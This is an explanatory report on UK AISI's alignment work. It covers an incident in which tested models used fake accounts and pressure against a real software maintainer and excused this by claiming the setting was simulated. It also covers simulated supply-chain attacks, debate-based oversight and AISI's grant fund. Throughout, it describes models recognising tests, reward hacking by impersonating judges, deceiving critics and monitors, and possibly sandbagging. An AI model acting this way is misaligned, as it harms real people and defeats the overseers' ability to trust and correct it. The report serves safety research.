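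Anthropic had at first treated its own incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. Tests of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence in the same direction, since what it wrote was sometimes more confident than its internal state. None of this proves that the model knew the truth, and a model's knowledge may be a matter of degree.

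### Whether newer models are better

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues put through the edited-summary experiment, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The share of attacking runs in which a model mentioned harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

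The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, its reasoning showed more awareness that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally hold back. AISI therefore thinks this awareness may account for part of the improvement.

Anthropic, the model's developer, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether later models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

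Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation from its earlier incidents. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both explanations could be partly true, but only better training is likely to help once a model is working for a customer.

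AISI suspects that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to answering questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. It could not check this because doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. In October, AISI was giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review it had announced in August. METR has a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's own incidents.

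All these experiments were simulations, so a model that reasoned that nobody was real was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour for that reason, and to count it as important evidence anyway. Their argument is strong because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse in July, when it was false.

### Carelessness and publicity

An article in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News cited the incident as a sign of "the lax state of safeguards" in the testing of agents. AISI replied that testers commonly allowed open internet access and disabled filters, and that a test without these measures would understate what a capable attacker could do with the model. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, but conceded that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It did not defend the absence of live monitoring.

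The concession was necessary because AISI had had warnings. One week before the alert, it had published its findings on cheating in hacking tests. *Updates on AISI's work* lists another warning from April: despite AISI's countermeasures, an agent in a sandbox had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred who one of its operators was. AISI had good reason to expect that some agent would misuse an open connection, though it could hardly have predicted the fake identities.

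AISI's other evaluations already had detailed controls on network traffic. The hacking tests, in which AISI asked agents to attack targets and removed their filters, had the least restricted network access of all. The agents needed to download tools, but allowing so much access looks like a poor trade-off in hindsight. AISI's description of the incident as behaviour surfacing in "a controlled evaluation" is also generous, since the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

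Others doubted how much the episode shows about the models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, and that testers can easily set them up to attack. Some people had already suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the powers of Mythos Preview for effect, and the same suspicion is natural here, because a frightening model advertises its maker's skill. AISI also gains from the episode, and wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

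The details do not fit a publicity stunt very well, since an organisation that wanted only attention would have had little reason to stress them. AISI had to ask GitHub for help cleaning up after its own test, and then published a list of its own failings. It also included facts that make the incident less alarming: the agents had not broken out of their sandbox, nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, and there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

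The sceptics are right that AISI's choices made the incident possible, as AISI itself said. AISI gave the agent a hard task and an open internet connection, but it did not tell it to create fake accounts or pressure a stranger. A company that gives an agent a difficult job and internet access is making much the same choices as AISI did.

### New security, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI planned changes to address the causes it had identified. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and the cyber ranges would get the network controls that other tests already had. Software would monitor each run live and could block actions. AISI would also check that every task was correctly specified and that the agent could solve it by the intended route. By 1 October, it had made enough of these changes to announce that most testing could resume.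 The companies have also tightened their controls. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without the hacking safeguards.

Live monitoring would probably have cut the July incident from days to minutes, depending on what the monitor checks. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed it, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its actions is of little use when the model reasons its way to a convenient answer. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

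The safest tests have no real targets. While rebuilding its security, AISI ran tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes scenarios that other models simulated in full, as in the sabotage tests, again with the misuse filters off. Astra was told only to complete a hacking evaluation, but it carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

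OpenAI's alignment tests showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This finding and AISI's can both be true, because OpenAI averaged over many kinds of restriction, while AISI tested one kind of attack with the filters off. A model can improve on average and still get worse on the behaviour that went wrong in July. AISI's narrower result is more relevant to anyone planning to let Astra work unsupervised on software.

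The result also calls for more caution than the headline suggests. A month later, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their edited-summary experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. They kept it in a larger test of eight models in 100 invented scenarios, and measured how often it recognised those as simulations. Astra may have attacked in September partly because it could tell that nobody would be hurt, in which case the simulation exaggerated the danger. Or, like Mythos 5, it may conclude that a situation is simulated whenever that is convenient. Testing which explanation is right would require a simulation that Astra could not recognise, which AISI was still trying to build.

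## Debate as a way to train honest systems

AISI tests models that companies have already trained for signs of misbehaviour. Its alignment researchers have also worked on how to train a model to be honest, even about work that people cannot check. Their most developed proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a weaker judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The theory has improved a good deal, and experiments in 2026 gave it some support, but nobody can yet use debate to show that a powerful model is safe.

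### Judging work that is too hard to check

Companies train models partly by having people, or other models, rate their answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. If a model produces a long research paper with a faked result and the rater misses it, training rewards the fakery. Methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided are called scalable oversight.

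Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Irving later became AISI's chief scientist. In a debate, two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit. A human then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent.

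In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how debate might work for software. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes only the step that relies on an outside library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses, which a human can look up without reading the rest of the code.

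According to Quanta Magazine, language models in 2018 were too weak to try this, so the three researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. Their main argument was an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The judge in the analogy is a computer limited to polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge sees only one side's answer and evidence, it can settle questions in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof the judge can check. With two debaters who play optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

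Debate's extra power comes from the alternating moves. "White can force a win from here" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another good move, and so on to the end of the game. Nobody could read through all the possible games, but two perfect players need to play only one, and the judge only has to look at the final board. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge has to inspect very little of the transcript even when the task is complex.

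The 2018 result assumes debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Real models have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows almost certainly that the number has factors, but the test does not reveal them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false. To win, Bob would have to identify a false one by factoring the number, a problem so hard that RSA encryption relies on it. Alice can't factor the number either, but she can make her claims without knowing the factors.

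This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can easily find it. Bob could challenge subclaims at random, but if Alice splits her claim into three at each of ten levels, he would trace the flaw to the last level in only about one in 59,000 debates. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

Irving and two Google DeepMind researchers, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, had earlier addressed this problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. This stops debaters from hiding flaws in their argument, but it also removes much of the benefit, since the programmer in the example above would have to document every line in advance.

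### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers published a better repair in June 2025. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. She is the prover and he is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives an opening payment if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
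2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
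5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the process on it from step 2.
6. At the bottom level a human judges the subclaim directly. Alice gains or loses by the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on the direction she named.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise at each level, so if Bob's lie survives until the human's verdict, he loses more than he gained from it along the way.

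For example, suppose the question is whether a monitoring tool is ready to use. It is ready only if three subclaims hold: it catches known attacks, it raises few false alarms, and the model it watches cannot switch it off. With one level of subclaims, the protocol sets the stakes at 1/9 for the opening payment, 1/3 for the check in step 4, and 1 for the human's verdict.

Suppose both debaters know that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, but neither knows which. Alice says the tool is ready anyway. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to challenge one subclaim, and he would choose wrongly two times out of three. Here he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 2/3, with exactly one of the three false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Whichever subclaim she sends to the human is true two times out of three,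 as Bob said, so on average she gains nothing there either. If she had admitted that the tool was not ready, she would have received the opening 1/9.

Suppose all three subclaims are true, Alice answers honestly, and Bob tries to win by casting unfair doubt. He gives each subclaim 90% and the main claim 70%, which is consistent if he says that exactly one subclaim fails 30% of the time. Alice's average opening reward falls from 1/9 (about 0.11) to about 0.08. But she can pick any subclaim and say that Bob's probability is too low. The human confirms that the subclaim is true, which earns her 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Her total is about 0.18, more than the 0.11 she would have got if Bob had been honest.

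### What the theorem proves

In the second case, Bob turned a 10% doubt about each subclaim into a 30% doubt about the whole claim, because the claim failed if any one subclaim failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × δ whenever the probability of each subclaim is off by at most δ. Here ρ is 3. If the tool needed only two of the three subclaims, Bob would have to make two fail together, so 10% doubts could produce a doubt of at most 15%, and ρ would be 1.5.

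The main theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument with d levels, she earns at least this much on average, however powerful Bob is:

1 / ρ^(d+1)

If she is not always honest, some Bob can hold her average earnings to

P(Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Lying therefore costs Alice money on average. It follows that at equilibrium, when neither player can do better by changing strategy, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that nearly all of them have stable arguments she can support.

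ρ also determines how long training takes, because the trainers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With ten levels, that is about 59,000 debates at ρ = 3 but only about 58 at ρ = 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect scientific and legal arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence to be fairly stable. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one false step ruins them, and the researchers suggest leaving those to proof-checking software. If an argument is unstable, Alice loses even when it is correct. The protocol is then useless for that question but still safe, because it does not endorse a falsehood.

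The theorem has three limitations. First, Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only when each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Second, the proof shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because each step requires already knowing the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way. Third, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

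The first version of the proof was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the main theorem did not follow. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found the error and corrected the definition. The July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

### From a game to a safety case

A theorem about the rules of a game does not show that a company's actual system is safe. ARIA, a government research funder, has a separate programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop proofs about what particular systems will do. To connect theory with practice, AISI uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Industries where failures kill people have long relied on them. In August 2024 AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence. In its first sketches, AISI argued that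 a model was unable to do serious harm, or that safeguards would contain it. Buhl and colleagues, all at AISI, wrote the debate sketch, which was the first detailed one based on the argument that a model able to do serious harm would not do so.

The scenario is a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research, the same kind of work as in AISI's sabotage tests. One copy advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, does one or two weeks' worth of human labour in perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't has four key claims.

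| Claim | Evidence offered | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Proof that good, efficient players exist; weak evidence that training can find them | How to show that the model is not holding back during training |
| Good play means correct answers, with few errors | Proof that obfuscated arguments lose on average, and that correct arguments win if they are stable | Whether the judges are reliable, and whether real research questions have stable arguments |
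| The error rate stays low once the model is in use | The company keeps training the model on debates about its real work | Works only where a few errors do little damage |
| So few errors cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage spread over many runs |

The second claim has the best theoretical support, but even there Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They also worry that good research taste may be hard to defend in step-by-step arguments, and that a debater might cheat by changing a term's meaning between subclaims. Cross-examination helps stop that kind of cheating, but prover-estimator debate does not. They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

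The fourth claim is more doubtful than its simplicity suggests. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors were random, the chance of ten in one run would be about one in ten million. But a model that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the next would have the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by debating every action, retraining the model frequently and resetting the data centre so that the model cannot coordinate across runs. Their argument therefore depends heavily on debate catching a cluster of errors quickly.

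*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the whole approach from the standpoint of safety engineering. Engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment work has mostly used them to justify finished models. The criticism applies more to AISI's inability arguments than to the debate sketch, which sets out how to train and run a system that nobody has built yet.

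AISI now pays outside researchers to work on gaps like these through The Alignment Project. Irving has continued the work elsewhere. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. By June 2026 he was chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit he had co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence.

### Does debate work in practice?

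Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting the text. Most studies also tested debate as a way to reach a verdict, without training the debaters to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was one exception, and the training it describes raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

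A much more direct test came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, judged by a weaker model that could solve only about two-thirds of them itself. In the baseline, the model tried to convince the judge on its own. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

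The solver in the baseline learned to trick the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline, and then held steady. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The steadiness matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

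Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training produces a critic that tricks the judge by default. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The solver's accuracy still improved, and letting the solver reply helped further. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly, which is awkward for a method that relies on the truth being easier to defend.

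Other groups have reported weaker results. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised the solver's accuracy while the critic's tricks got worse, perhaps because the problems were too easy. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used a stand-in for training that needs less compute, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the most persuasive one. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

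*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, without any training. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

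Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing. The theoretical case for debate depends on many rounds that narrow a dispute until a human can settle it. None of these experiments used more than a few rounds, and none tested the prover-estimator protocol, so they support the general idea of an AI critic much more than they support the theorem.

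### Biased judges

The theory also assumes that human verdicts are mostly right. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but training would teach a model to exploit any mistake people make consistently. Two studies from October 2026 tested how well people judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge questions about unfamiliar science, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI expert, which might be defending either answer, made no significant difference. The result is encouraging, but with only two possible answers and about 100 judges in each experiment, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to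 related questions, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its speech, adding jargon or slipping in a fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical speech might have a smaller effect. But a model trained on thousands of verdicts could find more persuasive tricks.

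The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) had earlier found the opposite bias in AI judges, who favoured the second speaker. Developers can fairly easily address this bias by having both sides speak at once or by running each debate in both orders.

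Other biases are harder to remove. Buhl and colleagues suggest limiting debate to subjects on which people have few systematic biases, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges. In their study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, although these people may simply have been better at judging. Combining several people's verdicts may also help. When Carro and colleagues did this by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

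Replacing the people with AI judges would be cheaper, and the safety case assumes a model that imitates human judgement. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from debate for AI judges, whether they judged alone or in panels. One model's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while another's seemed to fall. A capable AI judge might also collude with the debaters, which Buhl and colleagues hope to rule out by testing its ability to deceive.

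### Models that are honest only in training

A model might also debate honestly during training and then change its behaviour once in use. The risk is realistic, since Mythos 5 could usually tell simulated work from real work. Buhl and colleagues propose removing the difference between training and use. The company would keep running debates on the model's answers and actions after release and retrain it on the results, so that the model could never safely be dishonest. This is a good solution where mistakes do little harm, but it fails where a single action could cause a catastrophe, because the correction would come too late. For those cases they suggest debating possible actions before the model takes any of them, though they are far from confident in the idea.

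Exploration hacking is a subtler danger that arises during training. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model could resist becoming more honest by never making certain good arguments. Its scores would then level off as if it had nothing left to learn. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, she was probably playing close to her best. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

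Kenton and colleagues' experiment is slightly reassuring. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But they point out that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training.

A model that answers every question truthfully may still not act well. In AISI's simulations of the July incident, Mythos 5 could recognise, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. Training only on its answers would not have fixed this. The safety case partly addresses the problem by having the two debaters also argue about whether each action is the right next step. Buhl and colleagues still list the link between honest answers and aligned actions among their open problems.

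## The Alignment Project's research grants

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on gaps like those in the debate safety case. AISI hoped to enlarge the small field of alignment by recruiting mathematicians, economists and psychologists, including some who had never worked on AI safety. The fund opened with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, and AISI had chosen 60 projects. AISI promised a second round for that summer, but it now looks unlikely to happen in 2026.

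AISI had run smaller schemes before. Its Systemic Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI might disrupt services such as finance and healthcare. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber attacks and misuse, according to AISI's *Grants*.

### Who pays, and for what

AISI's partners at the launch included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and ARIA. In February 2026, AISI announced another £12 million and six new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

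Only some of the funders' contributions are public. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed C$1 million (roughly £500,000). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft, Anthropic or the British taxpayer.

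Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million and cover all eligible costs, including salaries. Recipients can also get computing credits for cloud computers or commercial models. These credits matter because few university departments can afford large experiments on modern AI. AWS and Anthropic contributed computing at the launch. Companies that apply may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a stake in the business.

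AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI paid for them directly. Applicants pointed out at a webinar that a university can take months to hire someone, and AISI agreed to let them include recruitment in their timetables.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each applicant first sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for assessing the outlines: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver the work. AISI planned to finish this stage a week after the deadline, which would have left little time for each outline.

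The 101 shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor" at AISI. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the proposals and chose 60 projects in eight countries. At most 7.5% of all applicants succeeded, compared with 59% of those on the shortlist.

The average grant is £450,000 if £27 million is divided among 60 grants. The true average may be lower, because AISI described the £27 million as "available" in February and only later as awarded, and the total may include computing credits. Grant sizes also vary a good deal. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), four Canadian projects each received 165,000 Canadian dollars, roughly £90,000, for one year with a possible second.

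### What AISI wants from each discipline

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. AISI divided the work by academic discipline so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the economics. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, AISI said it had deliberately favoured areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

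Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems learn from examples. Many different rules can fit the same examples, which makes alignment difficult. If a model gives honest answers throughout training, while reviewers check its work, it may have learned to be honest, or to be honest only when someone is checking. Its training score would be the same either way. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for ways to predict which rule a model will learn, and to detect during training that it is learning the wrong one. Another open question is how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further for other purposes.

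Complexity theory might show when a weak supervisor can reliably oversee a stronger system, and when this is impossible. Several questions in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* are about open problems in prover-estimator debate, such as whether the estimator's impractically slow procedure can be avoided. Others are about a model that gives advice when many answers are equally good. If a company asked for a research plan, for example, a misaligned model could always pick the acceptable plan that helps it later, and the company would find nothing wrong with the plan. AISI would like a method that forces the model to choose at random among the good plans.

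Economists have long studied how people can deal with others whose interests differ from theirs. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer who does not know everything a worker could do is best off paying a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the worker cannot do anything ruinous, such as sabotaging the firm. Nobody can safely assume that about a powerful AI system, so in *Economic Theory and Game Theory* AISI asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption. Researchers also have to consider that an AI system has a reason to hide its goals if it knows that training can change them.

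Cognitive science research deals with the people who rate a model's answers, because a model can learn to exploit mistakes they share. AISI's *Cognitive Science* suggests giving more weight to confident raters and pooling several people's judgements, similar to the weighted voting that helped human judges in the debate experiments. AISI also wants studies of people who check AI systems for sabotage, because someone who reads thousands of harmless records will probably stop paying attention before reaching a harmful one.

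Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity. AISI mainly hopes this work will produce a lie detector, but its *Interpretability* lists several ways one could fail. The detector might respond to false statements in general rather than to an intention to deceive. It might also stop working once developers use it in training, because a model penalised whenever the detector fires could learn to lie without setting it off.

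The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the project's agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Theory is a reasonable choice for a fund of this size, since employing a mathematician costs much less than a large training run, but it may be years before anyone can apply the results to a real model.

### Some of the funded projects

One grant addresses a weakness in AISI's own sabotage tests, which models often recognise as tests. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has funding for five full-time researchers for two years, led by Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. They plan to develop probes, simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, and steering methods, which change that activity. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its suspicion, its earlier good behaviour probably depended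 on knowing about the test. The team will also deliberately train models with this flaw, so that it can check its tools on cases where it knows the answer. It intends to publish the tools and data for anyone to use.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Statisticians in other fields have tools for this, and the best known is importance sampling. The tester deliberately uses too many risky prompts, then corrects for having done so:

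estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all failures, of p/q

Here n is the number of tests, p is how often that kind of prompt occurs in real use, and q is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of request, and the model fails on a tenth of those. The true failure rate is one in a million, so a tester who tried 10,000 ordinary conversations would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If half of the 10,000 test conversations contain the request, the tester sees about 500 failures. Each counts for 1/50,000, and the formula gives the true rate of one in a million. But the tester has to know which requests are risky and how common they are, so a model that fails only in response to a signal nobody suspected would still pass.

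The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying incentives for AI systems, including what they call memory design. A developer can decide what a model remembers, which may give people ways to influence AI systems that do not work on humans. The July incident, in which AISI's agents left notes on GitHub that later agents found and used, suggests that erasing a model's memory does little good if the model can store information elsewhere.

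At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, like a ball rolling downhill until it settles in one of many valleys. Nobody can say in advance which valley it will be. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball rolls without friction. It keeps moving, and a known probability distribution describes where it is likely to be. The project will test whether this works at a meaningful scale, and whether researchers can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

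LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce its incentive to deceive. The system also tracks the source of its information and how far to trust it.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results, because the awards are less than a year old and some projects will run until 2028. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an early paper published in September 2026, examines a way of teaching a model good behaviour between its initial training and the final adjustments. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded the researchers.

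### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason in the notice. The simplest explanation is that the money had run out, since by then AISI described the whole £27 million as awarded. The timing was also bad, because Burnham had just abolished DSIT, which ran the online application portal, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, had left.

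The delay matters more for this fund than for most. An economics professor who takes a grant for a year or two can easily go back to other subjects when it ends. AISI will enlarge the field only if some of these researchers stay, and they probably won't unless they can see where their next grant would come from.

### Is the fund too small?

The British government announced at the New Delhi summit that the Alignment Project's fund totalled £27 million (about $36 million). At the same summit, the conglomerate Reliance pledged investment that averages about $43 million a day, more than the entire fund.

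The fund looks much bigger when compared with other alignment spending outside AI companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The Alignment Project's total is three times that, though it will be spread over more than one year. The total is less than half the budget of ARIA's £59 million programme on safe AI.

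Irving said at the launch that progress on alignment was too slow compared with AI development. A fund of this size can do little about that directly, but it could do more by changing what talented people work on. The 800 applications suggest that a lack of money had been holding some of them back. AISI turned down more than 700 applications, but without knowing how many were good, it is hard to say how much more it could usefully have spent.

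### Company money and independence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are helping to pay for research into the dangers of their own products. There is a good case for making them pay, since the public would otherwise bear the cost of a problem they are creating. But researchers who hope for another grant may avoid conclusions that would annoy a funder.

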